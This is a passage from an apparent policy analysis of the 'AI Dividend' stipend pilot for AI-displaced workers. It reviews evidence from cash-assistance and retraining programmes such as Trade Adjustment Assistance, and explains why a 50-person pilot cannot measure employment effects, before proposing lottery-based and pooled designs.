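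*The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) followed the Seattle–Denver families through government records for four decades. In the two years after the payments stopped, adults who had received cash worked and earned about as much as the controls. Over the longer run they earned $1,800 a year less, in 2013 dollars, mostly because of a gap that opened between the ages of 50 and 60. Price and Song think the gap is related to retirement. Their estimate implies that each dollar of aid eventually cost recipients about three dollars in earnings, far more than studies of lottery winners find. They could match only about half of the participants from families with two or more children, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

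In their *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"* (2025), Price and Song report that after three years of payments, recipients' jobs required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language than the controls' jobs. The differences were small, at a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, but are unlikely to be due to chance. If the cash had helped people retrain, they should have moved into more skilled jobs.

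The AI Dividend differs from this experiment in ways that could help it. Its stipend probably doesn't shrink by 50 to 80 cents for each dollar earned, and its mentors seem to give more direction than the counsellors did. But the experiment is still the most direct test of adding cash to training, and it provides no evidence that the combination works better than training alone.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

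Few of the Seattle–Denver families had just lost a job to economic change. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962, was for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Under the rules in force from 2002, they could get tuition for courses lasting two years or more, and weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefit. Full-time students could draw benefits for about two years in total. Unlike the AI Dividend, the money usually depended on studying, though many workers got a waiver.

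*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises the government's evaluation, which compared TAA participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but were not eligible for TAA. About 66% of participants got some training, compared with 27% of the comparison group. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned either about the same as the comparison group or $3,300 less, depending on how the researchers chose that group. The evaluation estimated the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

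In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Workers whose applications were approved gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose applications were not. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
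|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Matched claimants of unemployment insurance | Similar workers whose cases went to stricter investigators |
| Period | Job losses mostly in 2005 and 2006 | 20 years of data |
| Follow-up | Four years | Ten years |
| Earnings | $0 to $3,300 lower in the fourth year | About $50,000 higher in total |

The comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. The official researchers matched people on age, education, past wages, time in the job and many other characteristics, but could not match them on ones they did not observe. For example, two laid-off machinists might have identical records, but only one has a cousin who is hiring. The other is more likely to sign up for a two-year course and would probably have earned less even without the course, so comparing the two makes the course look worse than it was.

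The official results depended on the comparison group. Participants did worse in a comparison with all unemployment insurance claimants, including people who found work within weeks. They did better in a comparison with people who had used up their benefits and so had also been out of work for a long time. In that comparison, people in TAA-funded training were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have a job by the end of the fourth year. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two sets of results as lower and upper bounds.

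Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators, instead of using matching. The Department of Labor assigned each group application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more than others. Suppose lenient ones approve 80% of applications and strict ones 60%, and workers whose cases go to lenient investigators earn $10,000 more on average over the next decade. If the two sets of workers are otherwise alike, the extra approvals, which affect 20% of workers, must account for the difference, so each approval raises earnings by $50,000 on average. The $50,000 is Hyman's actual estimate, and the other figures are invented for illustration. Outside job prospects, such as a cousin with a job to offer, don't bias this comparison because they don't affect which investigator gets the case.

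The method measures the effect only on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Workers whose cases were obvious might have gained more or less.

Many participants in the official evaluation also finished their courses during the Great Recession, while people who had skipped training had often found jobs before it began. In addition, four years is a short time to recover the cost of a two-year course. D'Amico and Schochet acknowledge both problems. Hyman's study handles them better and is probably the better guide to whether the programme helped workers in the long run.

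It is less clear whether the programme was worth the money. Training cost about $10,000 a year and the extended benefits about $15,000, so two years of both came to around $50,000. Hyman estimates the annual return at between 0% and 9.1%. He considers this a lower bound because some approved workers never used the programme, which dilutes the measured gain.

In the official evaluation, about half of the participants got income support without TAA-funded training, and they did worse than the comparison group in all four years. But some had waivers because they were about to retire, so their low earnings are weak evidence of how cash affects people who want to work. Hyman found no evidence that the benefits led people to put off looking for a job, and attributes the lasting gains to training. The strongest reason to offer both cash and training is that people may be unable to afford to finish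 a long course without the payments, but neither study shows how many could have done so.

Many of the workers Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was meant for never got any help. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years. Trade unions came to call the programme "burial insurance". As many as two million Americans may have lost their jobs to competition from China in the early to mid-2000s, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. The programme lapsed in 2022 and now serves only people approved before then.

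### Wage insurance

Most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job, not from time spent unemployed, according to the Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* Unlike ordinary unemployment insurance, wage insurance makes up part of that lost pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over, who had less time left to benefit from a long course. It paid up to half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000.

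The worker in the earlier example, who used to earn $4,000 a month, would gain $1,770 a month by leaving unemployment insurance for a job that pays $3,500. Wage insurance would raise that gain by $250, to $2,020, while an unconditional stipend would not change it.

Leibenluft reports that Hyman and two other economists compared workers just over 50, who could get wage insurance, with workers just under 50, who could not. Wage insurance raised workers' chance of being employed by 8% to 17% over the two years after they lost their jobs. That effect then faded to zero, but over four years the workers earned $18,000 more. The researchers concluded that the scheme brought in more revenue than it cost.

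This result is much better than that of the first year of Finland's trial, which also increased the financial gain from working. TAA's clients had usually held steady, fairly well-paid jobs, so they were more likely than the long-term unemployed Finns to have a job offer.

Wage insurance would suit laid-off Oracle engineers better than many of the AI Dividend's other recipients. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous wage to insure, and a freelancer's previous wage is hard to establish. The $10,000 limit would also need to rise for well-paid workers. If a worker's salary fell from $150,000 to $60,000, insurance that covered half the loss would pay $45,000 a year and reach the limit in less than three months.

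### Training for particular industries

TAA and the Seattle–Denver experiment let people choose from a wide range of courses, and many chose badly or were unlucky. Among TAA participants who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37% had a job in that occupation. Some charities instead choose an industry that is hiring, ask employers what they need and train people for those jobs.

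Per Scholas, where an AI Dividend organiser has taught, offers free courses for information technology jobs such as computer support. In an early randomised trial of three industry-specific programmes, including Per Scholas, people offered training earned about 18% more than the control group over two years. In a later trial called WorkAdvance, applicants offered a place at Per Scholas earned about a quarter more than the control group in the second year. The other three organisations in that trial, which mostly trained people for other industries, produced smaller gains or none, so industry-specific training does not guarantee higher earnings.

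Per Scholas also screened its applicants for basic reading and mathematics, and staff looked for people who were likely to finish the course and do well in the job. The lottery took place afterwards, among people who had passed, so the comparison is still fair, but the results apply only to people like them. A programme that took everyone would probably have a smaller average effect.

Screening and employer ties seem to reinforce each other. Employers have reason to keep interviewing a charity's graduates if the first few do well, and the charity can drop a course when employers stop hiring for it. A displaced worker choosing a course alone has neither screening nor employer ties to rely on. The AI Dividend's projects may give participants something to show employers, but its organisers do not appear to have announced any that have agreed to consider participants for jobs.

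These trials tested training and help finding a job, without a monthly stipend. Cash might let more people attend, especially parents who can't go several months without a wage. It might also attract people who are less interested in the course. The earnings gains at Per Scholas are therefore good evidence for its kind of training, but they don't show what adding $1,000 a month would achieve.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

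Leibenluft complains that officials and AI companies often cite TAA as a model without considering what went wrong with it. He wants help to arrive quickly, match the scale of the job losses, and leave workers free to choose their own path. That freedom is attractive, but Seattle–Denver suggests that people also need good advice about which jobs exist. TAA participants who had a career assessment were more likely to find work in the field they trained for, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

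Leibenluft also argues that most help should be open to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. Under TAA, officials had to decide whether imports had caused each layoff, and fear of helping ineligible workers kept out many who should have qualified. He writes that it would also be perverse to treat someone who loses a well-paid job to AI more generously than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. By contrast, Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes insurance only for people displaced by AI. Good evidence supports the wage insurance in the proposal, but officials would need a test of who qualifies, and AI's role in a layoff is at least as hard to establish as that of imports. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes another insurance scheme and estimates its cost.

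RAISE US, the training nonprofit that AI companies support, is closer to the industry-specific model. According to Boak, it aims to connect schools more closely with employers, and its partners include UPS, General Motors and IBM. At TAA's prices, its $500 million would pay for two years of training each for about 25,000 people. Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. If it eliminated that many, the money would retrain about one displaced worker in a thousand.

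A bigger worry is whether the skills will last. In Hyman's study, the annual gain in earnings had disappeared after ten years, which he attributes to skills becoming obsolete. The gain faded only in states where training was short. D'Amico and Schochet found that the length of a course made little difference, but they followed people for only four years, probably too short to see the gains fade.

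AI could make skills obsolete much faster. Suppose a worker gives up $10,000 to train, then earns extra income that starts at $15,000 a year and falls steadily to zero over eight years. The extra income totals $60,000, or $50,000 after the initial loss, which is in line with Hyman's estimate. If the advantage lasted only four years, the net gain would be $20,000. If the advantage lasted two years, the net gain would be $5,000, less than one year's tuition.

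This makes long courses riskier, but short ones are not obviously safer, since they may teach the skills that are easiest to automate. Among women in TAA-funded training, those who studied health care or office and administrative support did better than others. Chatbots can now do a good deal of office work, while much of health care must still be done in person. The computer support jobs that Per Scholas trained people for in its trials may be vulnerable too. Employers can say whom they want to hire this year, but they can't predict much better than anyone else which of those jobs AI will be able to do in five years.

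## What the AI Dividend can and cannot measure

The AI Dividend has 50 recipients, and none of the published accounts mentions a control group. Even with a control group of 50, the pilot would probably miss any effect on employment smaller than 28 percentage points. The four largest recent American trials found an average fall of 3.2 points. So unless the effect is far larger than in those trials, the organisers can't find out whether their programme speeds up or delays a return to work. They can still learn who asks for this kind of help, how hard it is to judge who qualifies, and what people do with the money.

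Larger trials have measured the effect of cash on work more precisely, but mostly among people quite unlike a laid-off programmer.

### How the recipients compare

In the 30 randomised trials that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, household income averaged $19,242 a year before the payments. About 53% of participants had jobs, 71% were women and 74% had children. The payments added about 40% to household income.

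An AI Dividend recipient can get at most $12,000 in a year. The table compares this with typical pay in the jobs recipients have lost or hoped to get.

| Worker | Typical full-time pay | $12,000 as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service worker, business support firms | $36,800 | 33% |
| Customer service worker, all industries | $44,770 | 27% |
| Computer science graduate aged 22 to 27 | $87,000 | 14% |
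| Software developer | $135,980 | 9% |

The customer service figures are medians for May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The figure for business support firms, which include outsourced call centres, is $17.68 an hour multiplied by 2,080 hours a year. The developers' median comes from the Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The graduates' median is a New York Fed estimate, reported in VnExpress' *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*. It covers only people with full-time jobs (New York Fed, 2026), so it probably overstates what someone who can't find a first job would have earned. Many of the AI Dividend's first recipients were low-income tech workers, so they may have earned well below these medians.

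The stipend might be nearly all of an unemployed person's income but only a small fraction of the pay they are looking for. It could therefore help a great deal with this month's rent without making unemployment more attractive than a job.

Call centre workers most resemble the people in the earlier trials, so the results from Los Angeles and the OpenResearch study probably apply best to them. They can also still look for similar work, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service jobs to fall by only 5% between 2025 and 2035, with about 289,500 openings a year as people leave. If AI takes over the work faster than that, those who wait for another call centre job will be less likely to find one.

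For an experienced engineer, research on severance pay is a better guide, and the effect probably depends on the engineer's savings. The Bureau projects that software developer jobs will grow by 10% over the same decade, so the problem would mostly be supporting people between jobs. That projection could easily be wrong because AI is quickly getting better at programming.

None of the earlier trials closely matches a graduate's situation. The OpenResearch study included many people in their twenties, but many of them already had jobs. Employment rates are also a poor measure of how graduates are doing. In early 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, but 41.5% were in jobs that don't usually need a degree, according to the New York Fed. The organisers therefore need to record what sort of job people get as well as whether they get one.

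Corinth and Mayhew found that the effect on employment was slightly more negative in trials whose participants had higher incomes. But average income across the trials ranged only from $9,204 to $31,836, so extending the pattern to someone who used to earn $136,000 would be guesswork.

### How large an effect could the pilot detect?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably find. "Probably" usually means 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power. For a difference between two percentages, the formula is

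minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share of people who find work, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recipients and controls. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all trials would fall short by bad luck. Adding another 0.84 standard errors reduces that to one in five.

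If each group has 50 people and half of them find work, the standard error of the difference in employment between the groups is √(0.25 × 0.04) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 28 points, the smallest effect the organisers could be reasonably sure of detecting. The cash would have to raise employment from 50% to about 78% or cut it to about 22%. The minimum would be similar, at 26 points, if two-thirds found work.

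| Recipients | Controls | Minimum detectable effect | Payments for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 40 points | $300,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 28 points | $600,000 |
| 250 | 250 | 12.5 points | $3 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 points | $12 million |
| 3,800 | 3,800 | 3.2 points | $46 million |

The bottom row shows what it would take to detect the average effect from the four large trials. The payments alone would total more than in any of the 30 trials Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, and about 150 times the AI Dividend's starting funds. The table also assumes that everybody answers the final survey. If 37% of people didn't, as in the average American trial, the organisers would need about 6,000 people in each group and $72 million. The larger sample would not correct any bias from the missing answers.

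A significant result from a very small trial would also be misleading. If the cash really lowered employment by 3.2 percentage points, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce a significant result only about 6% of the time. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least 20 points, about six times the true effect. Nearly one in five of these significant results would show a large rise in employment instead of a fall.

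The $3 million that the organisers hoped to raise could pay 250 people for a year. With a control group of the same size, they could just about detect a fall of 13 points, like the one in Compton among people with little or no work. They could also detect a gain in housing security as large as Compton's, which takes about 190 people in each group, but they would still usually miss an effect on employment of the size found in the OpenResearch study.

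These limits apply to the average effect across all recipients. To estimate the effect separately for graduates and experienced engineers, the organisers would need roughly these numbers in each group.

### Chosen by staff, from people they know

Without a control group, the pilot couldn't measure the programme's effect even with a thousand recipients. The organisers might compare recipients with published figures for other unemployed people, but staff choose who gets the money. They may favour people close to homelessness, applicants who seem keen to learn, or both, so it isn't clear which way the comparison would be biased.

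Recruitment also makes the stipend's effect harder to isolate. Kaitlin Cort, the founder of What We Will, told Brian Merchant that she noticed the shortage of junior jobs while trying to place graduates of her own programming classes, in an article excerpted on a discussion forum (alyaza, 2026). She has taught for three training programmes, including two in New York. Some early recipients may therefore have already had a mentor with industry contacts, unlike other unemployed programmers, and Cort might have helped them find work without the stipend.

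Recruiting through personal contacts is a sensible way to get money out quickly, and the trust it builds should make recipients more willing to answer surveys. But people recruited this way are less typical of workers displaced by AI, and if the programme isn't helping, they may hesitate to say so to a teacher they like.

### Which part of the programme helped?

Recipients get cash, mentoring and group projects together. If they did better than a control group, the organisers couldn't tell which part was responsible. Dean Grey, the recipient who spoke to Business Insider, credited the structure and companionship as well as the money. A weekly meeting costs much less than $1,000 a month, so a government deciding what to copy would want to know whether the meetings or the money mattered more.

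The training is also likely to differ between participants. Cort has said that the organisers may need to recommend careers in health care or skilled trades to some of them, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month*. That may be good advice, but an average result would then combine very different programmes, such as a year spent building a chatbot and a year spent preparing for nursing school.

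The organisers also don't know which recipients AI displaced. Suppose it displaced 30 of the 50, and the other 20 lost work for ordinary reasons. If the cash had no effect on employment among the 30 but lowered it by ten percentage points among the 20, employment across all 50 would fall by four points. It would be wrong to report that cash discourages AI-displaced workers from working, because the whole fall would have come from the other 20.

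Even with national data, economists disagree about why young graduates are struggling in the job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) largely blames low hiring across all industries, since the trouble isn't confined to industries that employ many graduates. New York Fed researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes newcomers harder to train, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. These explanations don't rule out a large effect of AI on programmers.

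The organisers could at least record a measure of AI exposure that is more consistent than an applicant's own view. California now has a public tracker that groups people claiming unemployment insurance by how exposed their old occupation was to AI. According to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker*, one of its measures estimates whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half, and another draws on Anthropic's index of how people use its AI. The organisers could apply the same measures to AI Dividend applicants at little cost. A high score wouldn't prove that AI took a particular job, but researchers could use the scores to check whether results differed between people from more and less exposed occupations.

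### After the year ends, and if everyone were paid

A year is too short to judge a programme that includes training. Workers in Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they retrained and came out ahead only later. An evaluation at 12 months would have recorded only the loss. A short evaluation can also overstate the benefits, because early gains in well-being may fade, as they did in the OpenResearch study. The organisers would need to follow participants for at least a couple of years after the last payment. This follow-up costs far less than the payments but is easy to leave out of the budget.

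A temporary payment also cannot show what people would do with a permanent one. Someone who knows the money stops in March has good reason to keep looking for work. Corinth and Mayhew suggest that a permanent income might change how much people invest in education and training. If it went to everyone, it might also change what they think about work.

Competition for jobs creates a further problem with scaling up. Suppose there are 100 unemployed programmers and 60 vacancies, and that without any cash, 30 people in each half of the group would get jobs. If one half is paid and searches a little less hard, 26 of them might get jobs, along with 34 of the others. Researchers comparing the two halves would estimate that cash lowered employment by 16 points, from 68% to 52%, even though 60 people are working, as before. If all 100 got the cash, employers might take longer to fill the 60 jobs, but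 they could still fill them.

A trial can also overstate the benefit of a training programme. If mentoring helps ten recipients get jobs that ten other applicants would have got, the trial shows a gain even though no more people are employed overall. In a pilot with 50 recipients, the applicants who lose out are scattered across the country, so a survey of participants would miss them. This matters most where jobs are scarce, as the AI Dividend's organisers expect them to be.

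Paying millions of people would also raise spending and possibly rents, and taxpayers would have to fund the payments. Alaska's annual payment provides some evidence because every resident gets it, so studies of its overall effect include any changes in local shops and wages. Besides the study that found no effect on work, Corinth and Mayhew cite one that found a 10% rise in income reduced work by up to 1.5% among men and 1.8% among married women. These findings are fairly reassuring, but Alaska's payment is small, and the state had not just lost a large share of its office jobs.

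Because of these problems, even a very good result from the AI Dividend would be weak evidence for a UBI. It would be more informative about temporary help for displaced workers, which Marinescu treats as a separate kind of safety net in *Resilient by Design*.

### What a small pilot can find out

A small sample is much less of a limitation when the question is whether something happens at all. If a problem affects one recipient in 20, there is a 92% chance of seeing it at least once among 50 people. The pilot is therefore well suited to finding out whether the stipend can affect other benefits. A state might count the stipend as income when calculating food stamps, or decide that someone who spends all week on a group project isn't available for work and can't get unemployment insurance. One such case would be enough to warn the next programme. But if none of the 50 lost any benefits, the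 true rate among similar people could still be as high as 6%.

The applications may be the most valuable data the organisers have. They could publish how many people applied, what work they used to do, how long they had been looking and whether they were getting any other help. Official records miss many of these people. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible for benefits in 2022 did not apply. According to Union of the Future Unemployed, 39% of eligible workers go without benefits. The first figure is much higher, presumably because it includes many people who would have been turned down. The application data would add to official records by including freelancers and new graduates, but it wouldn't show how common AI displacement is, since it covers only people who heard about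 the programme and thought it worth applying.

The organisers could also test whether anyone can judge AI displacement consistently. Two members of staff could read the same 100 applications separately and record whether AI had caused each job loss, and why. If they disagreed about 30 of them, any government that plans to restrict benefits to AI-displaced workers would have serious reason to doubt that it could decide consistently who qualifies. The test would take a few days' work, and as far as the published accounts show, nobody running a cash programme has tried it.

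Recipients can tell researchers how they use the money and their time. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, a pilot paid 100 people with low incomes from gig work or self-employment. They spent the money largely on necessities, including household supplies that food stamps don't cover, according to the University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. Of these recipients, 86 answered the surveys, which shows that a small programme can keep in touch with people whose work is irregular. Percentages from so few people are rough, but they are good enough to tell a common use of the money from a rare one. If 60% of 50 recipients said they spent most of the stipend on rent, the figure for similar people could be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

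Interviews would add details that questionnaire writers would not anticipate. For example, Eli Tan told Marketplace that Ms Weeks's mother and sister spent months on an air mattress and a couch in her Bay Area home.

The pilot could be particularly informative about what support people want. Attendance records would show which sessions people keep coming to voluntarily. Asking people who stop attending what support they want would be even more useful, though they are the hardest to reach.

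### Better designs for the same money

The cheapest way to improve the pilot's measurements would be to choose recipients by lottery. Staff could still accept applications all year and decide who qualifies, then draw names from the qualified applicants once a month. Those not drawn would form the control group. Separate draws for engineers, graduates and call centre workers would prevent any of these groups from ending up mostly among the recipients or mostly in the control group by chance.

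Staff may not want a random draw to decide whether someone facing eviction gets help. They could reserve a few places for emergencies and exclude those people from the comparison. There is far too little money to help everyone else, and a draw is at least as fair as judging whose story is most convincing.

Controls cost much less than recipients, so it makes sense to have more of them. With 25 recipients and 25 controls, the minimum detectable effect is 40 points. With the same 25 recipients and 300 controls, it falls to 29 points, about what 50 recipients and 50 controls would achieve at twice the cost in stipends. Beyond that, extra controls hardly help without more recipients. With 250 recipients and 1,000 controls, the minimum would be about ten points.

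The organisers could also use a waiting list. With $300,000, they could pay 50 people for six months each, starting 25 now and 25 six months later, and compare the two groups just before the second group's first payment. Everyone who qualified would be paid, which should also encourage the second group to keep answering surveys. But the comparison would last only six months, and people who know that money is coming may look for work differently while they wait. The organisers would have to promise the payments even to those who found jobs in the meantime, so that nobody had to stay unemployed to keep their place.

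State wage records would make missing surveys less of a problem. Applicants could give permission to use their records on the application form, before the draw, so that winners and losers were equally likely to agree. But a programme with recipients in several states would have to ask each state for access, and the records would still miss most freelance income. That might not be worth the effort for a pilot with 50 recipients.

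The organisers should also publish a plan before they see any results, naming one main outcome and the date on which they will measure it. If they compared 20 unrelated outcomes and the programme had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level. A published plan makes it harder to publicise such a chance result as the main finding.

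Separating the effects of cash and training is harder. The full design, as in Seattle and Denver, has four groups, which get cash, training, both or neither. With 25 people in each group, the organisers could detect whether cash makes training work better only if the difference were at least about 56 points. A simpler design would give everyone mentoring and draw lots for the cash. This might not change much about how What We Will operates, because it already worked with many people who weren't getting the stipend.

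The main outcome in that version could be whether people finish the training. Nicholas Salazar, who runs F4GI, told Business Insider that without resources "it is very difficult to invest in retraining". If he is right, the stipend should greatly increase the share of people still attending after six months. A pilot with 50 recipients and 50 controls could detect a rise from 40% to 70%. That result wouldn't show that the training leads to jobs, but it would test the organisers' central argument for combining the stipend with training. It is also about the only effect on behaviour that a pilot this small has a good chance of measuring.

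Several small programmes could also agree beforehand, at almost no cost, to use the same rules and survey. Twenty cities with 50 recipients and 50 controls each would together have enough people to detect an effect of about six points. Corinth and Mayhew found the existing trials hard to pool because they differed so much, even in whether unpaid care counted as employment.

### Larger studies under way

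The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, is studying people who claim unemployment insurance after working in occupations exposed to AI. According to the lab's *AI and the Future of Work*, the researchers will examine whether these workers claim benefits as often and for as long as others, and how the size and length of benefits affect their later jobs and earnings. They will also compare people's work before and after state training programmes. One of the project's two leaders is Benjamin Hyman, whose research on Trade Adjustment Assistance followed workers for ten years. The researchers had not published results by late 2026.

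State records cover far more people than any charity could pay, so the Lab should detect much smaller effects than the AI Dividend's organisers can. However, the Lab will be studying a payment that normally stops when someone takes a full-time job, and the claims data won't include graduates who have never worked.

The Lab also helped build the state's tracker. The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the tracker showed no evidence of a statewide surge in layoffs in occupations highly exposed to AI. The tracker can't detect companies that stop hiring junior workers. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) explains that the state updates the figures monthly and lets anyone download them, so other researchers can look for changes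 too.

In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered a study of whether a UBI would be feasible in California. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, the company is funding a commission, run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, that will draw up scenarios for mild, moderate and severe disruption and match policies to them. As announced, neither project will give unconditional cash by lottery to people who have lost work to AI.
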